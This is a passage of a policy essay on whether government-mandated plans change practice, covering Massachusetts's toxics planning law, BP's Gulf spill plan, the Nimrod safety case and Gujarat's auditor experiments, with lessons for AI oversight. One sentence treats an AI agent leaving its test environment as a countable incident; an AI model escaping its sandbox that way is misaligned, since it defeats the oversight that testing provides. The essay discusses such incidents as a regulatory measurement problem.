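For race and sex, contractors now face a penalty that could be much heavier, but they no longer have to analyse their own hiring. A company can sign the certification without finding out whether its recruitment excludes anyone. If it is unsure which of its programmes the government will consider unlawful, it may also drop some that are lawful.

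Employers that improved their hiring under the old executive order may keep their methods, as the former contractors in Miller's study apparently did. But the order had only stopped applying to those companies, whereas today's contractors could be sued for keeping a programme, so Miller's results are an uncertain guide to what they will do.

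## Plans to reduce toxic chemicals: a planning duty without a duty to carry out the plan

Miller argued that the gains in Black employment lasted because contractors, once they had to plan, found better ways to hire and kept using them. Massachusetts lawmakers counted on a similar effect when they passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. It requires factories to study how they could use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to make the changes they identify. Other states passed planning laws in the early 1990s, and a comparison of plants across the country suggests that such laws reduced pollution.

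### What a factory has to work out

The Act covers manufacturers and certain other businesses with at least ten full-time employees that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical, such as 10,000 pounds of toluene a year. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) enforces it. According to MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026), 425 facilities reported on 130 chemicals for 2024.

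Each facility reports each year how much of each chemical it used and where the chemical went. Suppose a glue factory uses 12,000 pounds of a solvent and ships 7,000 pounds of it in the glue. The other 5,000 pounds are by-product. Because the factory must measure by-product before any treatment, a chimney filter would keep some solvent out of the air but wouldn't lower the figure. To lower it, the factory has to waste less solvent or switch to something else.

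Every second year the facility also writes or updates a plan. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11*, the Act's planning section, requires an economic and technical evaluation of the ways to reduce each chemical in each production unit. The plan must list the changes the facility will make, their expected costs and savings, and a schedule. MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction Plan and Plan Update Guidance* (2024) adds that the facility must calculate the cost of using each chemical. Six months before the deadline, managers must tell all employees about the plan and ask for ideas, because people on the production line often know where chemicals are wasted.

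### Little checking and almost no duty to act

A plan needs two signatures. A senior manager certifies, under penalty of law, that it is true and complete. A toxics use reduction planner confirms that it meets the rules and shows a good-faith effort to find alternatives. The state trains or tests these planners and certifies them. The planner takes the place of a government reviewer but may have worked on the plan with the facility.

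The plan then stays at the factory, where state inspectors can read it but the public can't. MassDEP receives a summary, most of which is public unless the company claims confidentiality. The summary lists the options the facility considered, those it chose and those it had already carried out, and projects its chemical use and by-product two years ahead. MassDEP audits "several" plans a year. If it audited ten a year, the average facility would wait more than 40 years for an audit.

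A facility may reject a feasible, affordable option if its plan explains why. It may also abandon an option it had chosen if it explains that in the next plan. MassDEP can fine companies that fail to report, plan or pay their annual fee, but it promises in its guidance not to take enforcement action against a facility that can show it tried to keep to its own schedule. In the first section's formula, the expected penalty for not carrying out the plan is close to zero, so a firm that cares only about money will carry it out only if the firm's own benefit (B) exceeds the cost (C).

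The state also lowers C. The annual fee, which depends on the number of chemicals and workers, pays for free and confidential advice from an Office of Technical Assistance. In an article on the state's website, Reibstein says the office had 20 to 30 people in the 1990s, most of them engineers who visited companies. The fee also supports the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI) at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, which trains staff and has a laboratory where companies can test safer cleaning products.

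### Savings that factories had not looked for

Acushnet, a manufacturer, once spent $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, to clean oil from metal rings for car bearings. During the Act's first decade, it switched to a cheaper water-based cleaner that worked just as well. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction*, the firm's director of environmental affairs credited the Act with pushing the company further, though Acushnet had already committed to environmentally conscious planning when the Act passed.

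A 1997 evaluation of the programme put companies' reported savings at $88.2 million, against compliance costs of $49.4 million. The agencies that run the programme organised the evaluation, which included three studies by independent contractors (TURI, *Evaluating Progress*, 1997). The agencies had an interest in a good result, and a few large savings could account for much of the total. Even so, the figures fit Coglianese and Lazer's argument that firms may miss savings because looking for them costs money.

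*Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash, 2005) reports further evidence for this from a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities by Richard Andrews and colleagues. Some of the facilities had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer required one. Their managers reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at facilities without a system, but no significant difference in other areas. Energy and spilled materials cost a company money, so these may be the areas where it gained most from looking for improvements.

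A mandate may do less for companies whose managers don't care about the result. Coglianese and Nash describe a debate among researchers and officials about whether the management system or the manager's attitude matters more. One experienced consultant thought companies that adopted a system because they wanted to manage themselves well would do better than those pressured into it. If attitude matters more, a planning law will mainly produce documents at the firms that most need to change.

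### Massachusetts's falling totals

Between 1990 and 2024, facilities' reported use of listed chemicals fell from 1.2 billion to 561 million pounds a year, and by-products fell from 127 million to 57 million pounds. MassDEP calls the programme a resounding success but warns that progress cannot be measured from these raw totals, because the list of chemicals and the reporting thresholds kept changing. In 2007, for instance, a higher threshold for some chemicals cut the number of reports by about a quarter.

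MassDEP therefore tracks a fixed set of chemicals and industries from 2007 and adjusts for how much the factories produce. If a factory makes 10% fewer machine parts and its by-product drops from 100 to 80 pounds, MassDEP divides 80 by 0.9 to get 89 pounds and counts a reduction of 11%, not 20%. The table gives MassDEP's figures, which leave out trade secrets.

| Measure | 2007 (million pounds) | 2024 (million pounds) | Change | Change adjusted for production |
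|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals used | 792 | 375 | −53% | −71% |
| By-products | 75 | 51 | −33% | −59% |
| Shipped in products | 271 | 227 | −16% | −49% |
| Released on site | 6.2 | 1.6 | −74% | −84% |
| Sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal | 25 | 27 | +6% | −35% |

The adjustment is large because the facilities reported that production rose by 63%. But it does not account for closures. One company, Styrolution, accounted for over a quarter of the 792 million pounds of use reported in 2007, and it stopped operating in Massachusetts in 2014. A quarter is 198 million pounds, nearly half of the 417 million pound fall in use. Without Styrolution in the 2007 figure, the adjusted fall would be roughly 60% instead of 71%.

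Another problem is that the state counts progress from 1990, but the first plans were not due until July 1994. The Act could still have caused some early reductions, since facilities were already reporting their chemicals, but completed plans could not have. Jason Scott Johnston, whose work Coglianese and Nash summarise, found a clearer case of this timing problem in a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers. About 300 firms had reduced their environmental impact compared with 1992, but many of their improvements came before the programme began in 1998.

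### How comparing states isolates the effect

Massachusetts's own figures can't show what its factories would have done without the Act. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, addressed this problem by comparing plants in the fourteen states that required pollution prevention planning with similar plants in states that didn't, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

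In an invented example of this kind of comparison, a plant in a state with a planning law releases 100,000 pounds a year before the law and 60,000 afterwards. Over the same years, a similar plant in a state without such a law goes from 90,000 to 65,000. The first plant cut its annual releases by 40,000 pounds and the second by 25,000, so the law's estimated effect is a cut of only 15,000 pounds a year.

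Comparing each plant with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between the two plants, such as size or age. Comparing the two plants' changes then removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a recession, a federal rule or a cheaper solvent. The method assumes that both plants would have made the same reductions if neither state had passed a law. With thousands of plants, oddities at any one plant matter much less.

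Bennear found that plants with a planning duty reduced their releases more than plants without one and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, summarising an earlier presentation of her research, put the difference in reductions at nearly 60,000 pounds. This is presumably an average per plant, since a total that small across 14 states would be negligible.

If so, the figure does not describe a typical Massachusetts factory. Facilities in the state released about 21 million pounds on site in 1990, an average of roughly 31,000 pounds each, so most had far less than 60,000 pounds to cut. Very large plants in other states probably account for much of the average reduction. The finding is still more persuasive than the Massachusetts totals because it includes an estimate of what would have happened anyway.

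### What else could explain the difference

The plants reported their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register. A plant that plans carefully may find emissions it had overlooked and report more, which would make the planning law look less effective than it was. Another may learn which estimation method gives the lowest figure. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* makes a similar point about monitoring, which can raise or lower reported releases depending on whether regulators can verify them.

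Massachusetts's accounting rules offer some protection. If a factory buys 12,000 pounds of solvent and reports only 9,000 in its products and waste, an inspector can ask about the other 3,000. The factory must also keep documents that support its figures. But the rules only help if someone checks the records, and MassDEP audits few plans.

Reporting thresholds can make reductions look larger than they are. If a factory cuts its use of toluene from 10,500 to 9,500 pounds, it drops below the threshold and no longer has to report it. Anyone who treats the missing report as zero will record a reduction of 10,500 pounds instead of 1,000. Thirteen facilities left the Massachusetts programme in 2024 because they had reduced their use below the thresholds, and nine because they closed. Facilities in planning states have an extra reason to get below a threshold because they then no longer have to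 plan. That incentive produces some real reductions as well as misleading figures.

Other policies also encouraged companies to cut pollution. Sam (2009) describes the 33/50 programme, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to voluntarily reduce releases of 17 chemicals between 1991 and 1995. Because the programme was federal, it should not by itself explain a difference between states, unless plants in planning states were more likely to join. Policies that states adopted together with planning are harder to rule out as explanations. Massachusetts introduced fees, detailed accounts and visiting engineers under the same Act as the planning duty, so its results reflect the combined effect of all these measures.

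Enforcement of other rules may have mattered too. Coglianese and Nash discuss the EPA's effort to clean up the Charles River in Boston. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson found that setting a goal there also drew attention to inspections, and they credited the resulting enforcement with a major part in improving water quality. Similarly, a state that cared enough about pollution to require plans may also have enforced its older laws more strictly.

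### Public figures on pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory let people look up which toxic chemicals a nearby factory was releasing. According to TURI's *About Toxics Use Reduction (TUR)*, the inventory's publication in 1989 increased demand for policies that cut pollution at its source. Companies then had to consider how neighbours, customers and journalists would react to their figures.

There is some evidence that this kind of pressure works. Sam cites research showing that facilities in richer communities go well beyond what water pollution rules require, and anecdotal reports that community pressure makes companies do more than the law demands. In a study that appears in Coglianese and Nash, Paul Kleindorfer examined almost 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities and also found that community factors affected accident and injury rates.

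Public reporting applied in every state, so it can't explain Bennear's result by itself. But planning may have worked partly because plants also had to report their releases publicly. A manager who knows that next year's figures will appear in the local newspaper has a reason to choose the better options in the plan. Bennear had no group of plants that planned without publishing their releases, so she couldn't test whether planning would have had the same effect without public reporting.

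### Whether cheap improvements run out

If factories make only the changes that save them money, progress should slow once they have made the obvious ones. For *Low Hanging Fruit*, Campbell and Levenstein interviewed toxics use reduction planners in Massachusetts and concluded that planning had led to only limited change. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bennear's finding, because plants can reduce releases more than their counterparts in other states while leaving their main production processes alone.

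Coglianese and Nash report a discussion in which many participants doubted that planning alone could achieve much more. They thought the largest improvements required heavy capital spending or a different business strategy, and that governments would have to prescribe technologies or set strict limits to get them. Small companies and those with thin profit margins might not be able to afford major changes even if their plans identified them.

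In Massachusetts, after a first plan and two updates, a facility can instead write a plan to save energy, water or other resources, or adopt an environmental management system. This spares a factory from re-examining the same solvent every two years, but it also lets the factory give less attention to toxic chemicals.

In the state's figures, reductions slowed and then sped up again. For a fixed set of chemicals and industries, by-products adjusted for production halved between 2000 and 2008, then fell by 23% between 2008 and 2016 and by 42% between 2016 and 2024. Much of the last fall came in 2023 and 2024, so changes at a few large plants could be responsible. Coglianese and Nash suggest that gains may also come late because companies don't act on what they learn until they next redesign a product or production line. Without comparable figures for other states, it is impossible to tell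 how much the later plans contributed.

### How an AI safety plan compares

In *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, Nash proposed the Act as a possible model for regulating nanomaterials, extremely small engineered materials whose risks were still uncertain. She argued that when regulators lack definitive information, a policy that produces information and makes managers pay attention is worth considering. The same reasoning applies to AI, but AI developers have weaker incentives to act on what they find.

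A factory pays for every pound of solvent it wastes, so it often saves money by reducing pollution. An AI developer has less to gain from preventing harm to strangers, and it may lose customers if stricter safeguards make its model refuse harmless requests.

AI also lacks a common measure like pounds. Pounds are a crude measure of danger because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, but a pound of toluene is the same in every factory and every year. AI developers can count incidents or failed tests, but they define incidents differently and change their tests as models improve. A government could make all recipients of public computing time count the same thing, such as each time an agent left its test environment. It would still have to avoid penalising companies that found more incidents because they looked harder. Counts of cyberattacks on defence contractors have the same problem.

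Massachusetts keeps companies' plans to reduce toxic chemicals private and publishes the results. California's SB 53 does roughly the reverse, making safety frameworks public and keeping incident reports confidential. Publishing each developer's yearly incident figures would put more pressure on companies than publishing another policy statement, if someone checked the figures.

The technical help would be easier to copy. Public computing centres already employ people to help users run their programs, and they could add engineers to help test models for dangerous abilities. A small team that couldn't afford such staff would then get some benefit from planning, and could discuss a problem in confidence before it became a breach.

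But even a well-designed measure would work better for routine pollution than for rare disasters. Factories release chemicals every day, so a good plan can show results in the next year's figures. An AI developer could go years without a catastrophe with a poor plan, and neither the developer nor the government would necessarily know the plan was poor.

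## Approved safety plans that failed: Gulf of Mexico oil spills and the Nimrod aircraft

Governments have officials approve plans for rare disasters in order to catch poor plans. Officials had approved the relevant safety documents before a British military aircraft caught fire in 2006 and before an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, but in both cases nobody had properly checked the document's most important claims.

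### BP's spill-response plan

Companies drilling in US federal waters need a government-approved plan for dealing with oil spills. BP's plan for the Gulf ran to nearly 600 pages, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the offshore regulator, approved it in 2009. On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. Oil poured from the well, about 5,000 feet below the surface, for 87 days.

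In its plan, BP assumed a worst-case blowout of 250,000 barrels a day and claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. Federal scientists later estimated that the well leaked about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by the end, so the claimed capacity was about eight times the initial rate of the leak.

The scientists put the total at 4.9 million barrels. Skimmers, which collect floating oil, recovered about 3% of it, and crews burned another 5%. Skimming and burning removed about 390,000 barrels over the whole response, less than the plan had promised for a single day. BP also captured about 17% at the well, using equipment it had to design or adapt during the spill.

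The claimed capacity was so far off partly because of how federal rules calculated it. A company took the amount of fluid the manufacturer said each skimmer could handle in 24 hours and counted 20% of it. The discount was meant to allow for darkness, rough seas and thick oil. A skimmer rated at 50,000 barrels a day counted as 10,000, however thinly the oil had spread by the time a boat reached it. BP could meet the requirement by listing enough skimmers, without showing that they would find enough oil to collect.

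The plan also contained errors that a careful reader should have noticed. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Deep Water* (2011), the plan listed walruses among the animals that a Gulf spill might harm, although none live there. One of the wildlife experts it named had died several years earlier, and a web link for a spill-response company led to a Japanese entertainment site. Somebody had evidently copied text about colder waters without checking that it applied to the Gulf.

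*Why BP is not very slick in an emergency* (spiked, 2010) describes a June 2010 congressional hearing where the chief executives of the five largest oil companies faced questions about their spill plans. Congressional investigators had found that the plans of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were almost identical to BP's, and three of the four also mentioned walruses.

Some shared text was reasonable, because the companies worked in the same sea and used many of the same response contractors. But a company that copies another's analysis learns nothing about the risks of its own wells. MMS could have found the copying by comparing two of the plans.

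The regulator also had a conflict of interest, because it collected the government's royalties from the wells it was supposed to police. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports the commission staff's finding that, once the disaster began, at most four or five MMS employees in Houston were trying to oversee BP's efforts, which one of them compared to standing in a hurricane.

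### Clarke's "fantasy documents"

A decade earlier, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke had called plans like these "fantasy documents". He used the term for plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage. In his account, such plans have no realistic chance of working but reassure people that someone is in control. His examples include preparations for nuclear attack, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills.

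Ordinary emergency plans are based on experience, as when a school uses fire drills to learn roughly how long it takes to empty the building. Someone planning for an unprecedented disaster has no such experience and may treat it as a larger version of something familiar. Oil companies had plenty of experience with small spills. The US *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill* says that the national response system deals effectively with about 1,500 spills a year, but that the Deepwater Horizon spill exposed deficiencies in planning for an uncontrolled release from an offshore well.

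Clarke had seen similar problems in Alaska, where he interviewed people in July 1989 after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground. Alyeska, owned by the seven oil companies behind the Alaska pipeline, was mainly responsible for the immediate response, which its contingency plan set out in detail. Clarke reports that when a state official asked Alyeska to prepare aircraft with oil dispersants, some of the aircraft and chemicals were as far away as Arizona.

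People who write fantasy documents are not necessarily lying. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, observes that organisations can be very overconfident, including those that handle dangerous activities. Regulators can encourage false confidence by insisting on a plan for every disaster. A company could start drilling after submitting an optimistic plan, but might expect MMS to refuse permission if it admitted that it could not control a deepwater blowout. At the 2010 hearing, ExxonMobil's chief executive conceded that the industry was not well equipped to deal with such spills once they happened, although his company's approved plan had given a different impression.

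Clarke's idea suggests that reviewers could ask whether anyone has ever carried out the promised step under similar conditions and at a similar scale. For stopping BP's leak, the answer was mostly no. Legal Planet quotes the commission's staff as finding that BP had no available, tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which takes a long time. Reviewers could have asked this without predicting how the accident would happen.

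### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. BP's plan mainly described what the company would do after an accident, whereas a safety case argues that the operator has already adequately controlled the risk of one. For example, an aircraft's safety case might claim that leaking fuel cannot catch fire in a certain compartment. The argument could be that the fuel couplings rarely leak and that insulation covers every hot pipe, with leak records and inspections as evidence. A reviewer could challenge the claim by finding a history of leaks or a gap in the insulation.

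Britain has required safety cases at nuclear sites since 1965, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. It extended the requirement to offshore oil in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the fire, thought an operator should use a safety case to demonstrate to itself that its activities were safe. The document would also give the operator and its regulator something to discuss as conditions changed.

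People who write safety cases know in advance what conclusion they are supposed to reach, so they may look harder for evidence that a system is safe than for evidence that it isn't. *Safety cases*, the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, lists a "good news culture" and an underlying assumption of safety among the symptoms of a poor case. Another symptom is deferring easily fixed problems to an action plan with uncertain dates, as US defence contractors could do with missing security controls.

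The guide also describes traps that the safety researcher Tim Kelly identified. The biggest is treating the document as the goal. Organisations may put it on a shelf and never consult it again, or produce elaborate coloured diagrams that make a weak argument look convincing. Kelly also thought that organisations too often had people who could write a safety case but nobody who could challenge it.

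### The Nimrod's safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, the crew of Nimrod XV230 received a fire warning over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, within 90 seconds of refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

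The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry at the Defence Secretary's request and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The original design and later modifications had created this danger, which had gone unnoticed for years.

The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case that should have identified the danger. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built and modified the Nimrod, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

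BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the risk that a hot duct could start a catastrophic fire, was in both groups. For many open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained unresolved.

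The ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully. Instead, it left a relatively junior person to manage the project with too little supervision and signed off the work. The team then assessed the remaining risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting. It later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, QinetiQ's task manager had either signed off reports he had not read or approved others doing so. An official who saw QinetiQ's signature would reasonably have assumed that an expert had checked the analysis.

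An incident also contradicted the assumption that the system was safe. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He found that many of the people involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But BAE Systems' predecessor had added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF was using its ageing Nimrods more heavily by the late 1990s. The earlier flights could not show whether an older aircraft was safe under these new conditions.

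After the review, BAE Systems (2009) apologised unreservedly and accepted full responsibility for its failings. It said it had already applied the lessons from mistakes in its safety review.

### What approval missed

The officials who approved these documents were badly placed to challenge them. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* reproduces the commission's main conclusions, which include a call for reforms to ensure that offshore regulators have technical expertise and political autonomy. The Nimrod team worked in a defence organisation that was repeatedly being reorganised and was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. QinetiQ, by contrast, was a specialist company whose staff could presumably have understood the reports if any of them had read them.

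Neither approval depended on a realistic test. Federal rules required oil companies to hold spill exercises, but launching a few skimmers doesn't show that a whole fleet can collect half a million barrels a day from a spreading slick. For the Nimrod, a good test would have been to follow the hot ducts through an aircraft, look for places where fuel could reach them, and compare the results with its history of leaks. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a talk to an oil industry conference, reports that leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm.

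BP and MMS also seem to have both believed that a disaster was very unlikely. BP's exploration plan for Macondo said an accidental spill was unlikely, and MMS let the work go ahead. BP later agreed to pay $20.8 billion to settle civil claims by the federal government and five Gulf states. The prospect of such a loss gave BP a strong financial reason to prepare properly. But a company that thinks a disaster is almost impossible will give little weight to its cost, so even very heavy liability may not make it write a better plan.

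### Were the reviewers to blame, or the documents?

Defenders of mandated safety plans can reply that poor review and incompetence caused both failures, and that better people would have produced better results. The Nimrod case strongly supports this view. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. Rather than abolish safety cases, he wanted the ministry to write them itself, keep them short and involve the people who operated the aircraft.

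The Nimrod's safety case was therefore not a fantasy document in Clarke's sense, because the danger it missed was one that could have been reduced. Engineers knew how to keep fuel away from hot pipes, and after the crash the RAF stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and stopped using the hot-air system in flight.

The reply is only partly convincing for BP. A competent reviewer would have removed the references to walruses and questioned the recovery figures, but could not have made skimmers collect oil that had spread too thinly. But the reviewer could have refused approval until the industry had a way to cap a deep well. BP capped Macondo in July 2010 with equipment it assembled during the spill, and by February 2011 four other large oil companies had an interim containment system ready. The industry lacked this ability in April 2010 but developed it within a year, once companies had a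 reason to pay for it.

Even where incompetence was the problem, governments cannot assume they will be more competent next time, and hiring an outsider does not guarantee competence. In the Nimrod case, the ministry had an independent adviser. Proposals such as California's outside verification of AI safety frameworks could fail in the same way if the verifiers do not examine the evidence themselves. An auditor's incentives matter too, but the Nimrod review found more basic failings, such as not reading the reports and not asking intelligent questions.

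### What changed afterwards

The US government broke up MMS and by October 2011 had given safety, leasing and revenue collection to separate agencies. The commission had also recommended that the Coast Guard, the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal ocean agency review and approve spill plans, and that the public be able to comment on them. Lavelle (2011), in *The Next Oil Spill*, describes the commission's wider message that both companies and government overseers needed a radical overhaul.

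Companies drilling in deep water now had to show that they could obtain equipment to contain a blowout. In July 2012 the new safety agency tested this by having the industry lower a capping device to the seabed, under nearly 7,000 feet of water, and check that it held pressure. The test was much better evidence than a list of equipment, although the crew did not have to approach a well gushing oil.

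The agency's everyday oversight improved less. GAO reported in 2016 that the agency's restructuring had not fixed long-standing deficiencies. The US Gulf had no other blowout on Macondo's scale in the decade after 2010, but such disasters are so rare that this is weak evidence of whether the reforms worked.

Britain accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). The main result was the creation of that authority in April 2010 to regulate military flying. The government rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", which would have discouraged authors from assuming from the start that a system was safe.

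The ministry also commissioned a second Nimrod safety case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts its consultancy fees at more than £3 million, which is over seven times the reported minimum cost of the first. The RAF retired this version of the Nimrod in 2010, so its later record can't show whether the extra money made it safer.

In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave praised the new Military Aviation Authority for its rapid progress. But the authority says in its manual that its audits found safety cases poorly defined and therefore poorly understood, especially while the forces were acquiring new equipment. Too often, a safety case was a collection of evidence with no clear argument connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The authority commissioned outside researchers, who reported in 2016, and revised its rules in response.

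These audits were an improvement on the process that approved the Nimrod, because a regulator was looking for weak safety cases and reporting what it found. But they also show that some of the old faults had survived the reforms. It is harder to establish whether better safety cases would prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases, even though more industries are adopting them.

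## What makes a required plan change practice

The table compares the eight cases. The last column gives the effect on safety, or on whatever else the requirement was meant to improve.

| Case | What the government required | Who reviewed it | How anyone checked practice | What a breach cost | Whether results were public | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's national AI models | Benchmark scores, with a small part for safety, and an independently built model | The ministry and ten outside experts | Benchmarks and training logs, every six months | Loss of free processors | Overall scores, with no separate safety score | The ministry dropped a team over independence; no known effect on safety |
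| Public supercomputers and grants | An answer on ethics in larger British calls; rarely anything on AI risk in American grants | Other applicants or appointed experts | Requests for information, with no timetable | Suspension of access | No known safety results | Unknown |
| US federal AI contracts | Documents on request and notice of weaker safeguards | The agency buying the system | Optional tests by the agency | Suspension or a lost order | No known test results | Too early to tell |
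| California's SB 53 | A safety framework that the developer must follow | Nobody before it takes effect | Incident reports and staff complaints | Up to $1 million per violation | Frameworks, but not incident reports | No known penalties; effect on practice unclear |
| Defence cybersecurity | A security plan covering 110 controls | Mostly the contractor | Self-assessment, with few outside audits | Up to triple damages for false claims | Settlements | Auditors found basic controls missing; effect on theft unknown |
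| Affirmative action | A plan with hiring goals | The Labor Department, if it selected the workplace | Evaluation of about 2% of workplaces a year | Back pay or, very rarely, exclusion | Workforce data went to the government | Modest gains before 2000, none visible afterwards |
| Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts | A plan, with no duty to carry it out | A certified planner | A few state audits a year | Fines for not planning, but not for failing to act | Plan summaries and chemical use | Larger pollution cuts in states with planning laws |
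| Oil spills and the Nimrod | A spill-response plan; a safety case | Officials, with an independent adviser for the Nimrod | Exercises and paperwork, but no realistic test | Liability after an accident | The main faults emerged after the accidents | Both approved documents failed |

Large penalties don't explain the last column. BP had more to lose than any other company in the table and still prepared badly. Massachusetts factories paid no penalty for ignoring their plans, yet plants in states with planning laws reduced pollution more than plants in other states. They could often save money by wasting less, and their neighbours could look up their pollution figures.

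The cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most. Better evidence comes from experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed particular parts of a pollution-control scheme and compared otherwise similar factories.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required some of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, factories could often buy a report for less than it cost to take the pollution samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Officials at the state pollution board thought the audits were useless for enforcement.

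Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to audits by private firms in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
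- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants paid under the old rules.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 40,000 or 35,000 to the others.

For the study, engineers also repeated auditors' readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the true share was about 56%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

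Plants also responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This result is less certain than the one on honest reporting because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contributed to it. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

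The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. In the first section's formula, honest audits raised p, the chance that a check finds a breach, at all the plants, but plants cut pollution only where q, the chance that a breach brings punishment, was also high.

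Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment, and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

California's new law on AI auditors sets standards for their independence, but Gujarat already had such standards when its auditors were routinely misreporting. The proposal to have California officials assign auditors to developers is closer to what worked in the Gujarat experiment, especially if the state also controls the auditors' pay and repeats some of their tests.

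### The limits of more inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network involved, 481 of 960 plants were in the group with extra inspections. These plants were each due one visit early in the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three visits a year on average. They only slightly increased their compliance.

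The researchers think the extra visits achieved little because they were assigned at random. The board normally concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In the researchers' simulations, inspections of plants the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. An earlier version of the study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2014), estimates that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to catch an extreme polluter.

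A funder with few inspectors should send most of them to the riskiest projects. The Labor Department selected contractors for inspection by alphabetical order or contract value, which was unbiased but wasteful. However, a funder that chooses freely can spare its favourites or harass its critics. It also can't concentrate on the worst offenders unless it knows roughly who they are. Even Gujarat's pollution board had poor information about pollution. A computing ministry would know less about which AI projects were dangerous, so it would need some random inspections to find risks it had overlooked.

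### Promises made under threat

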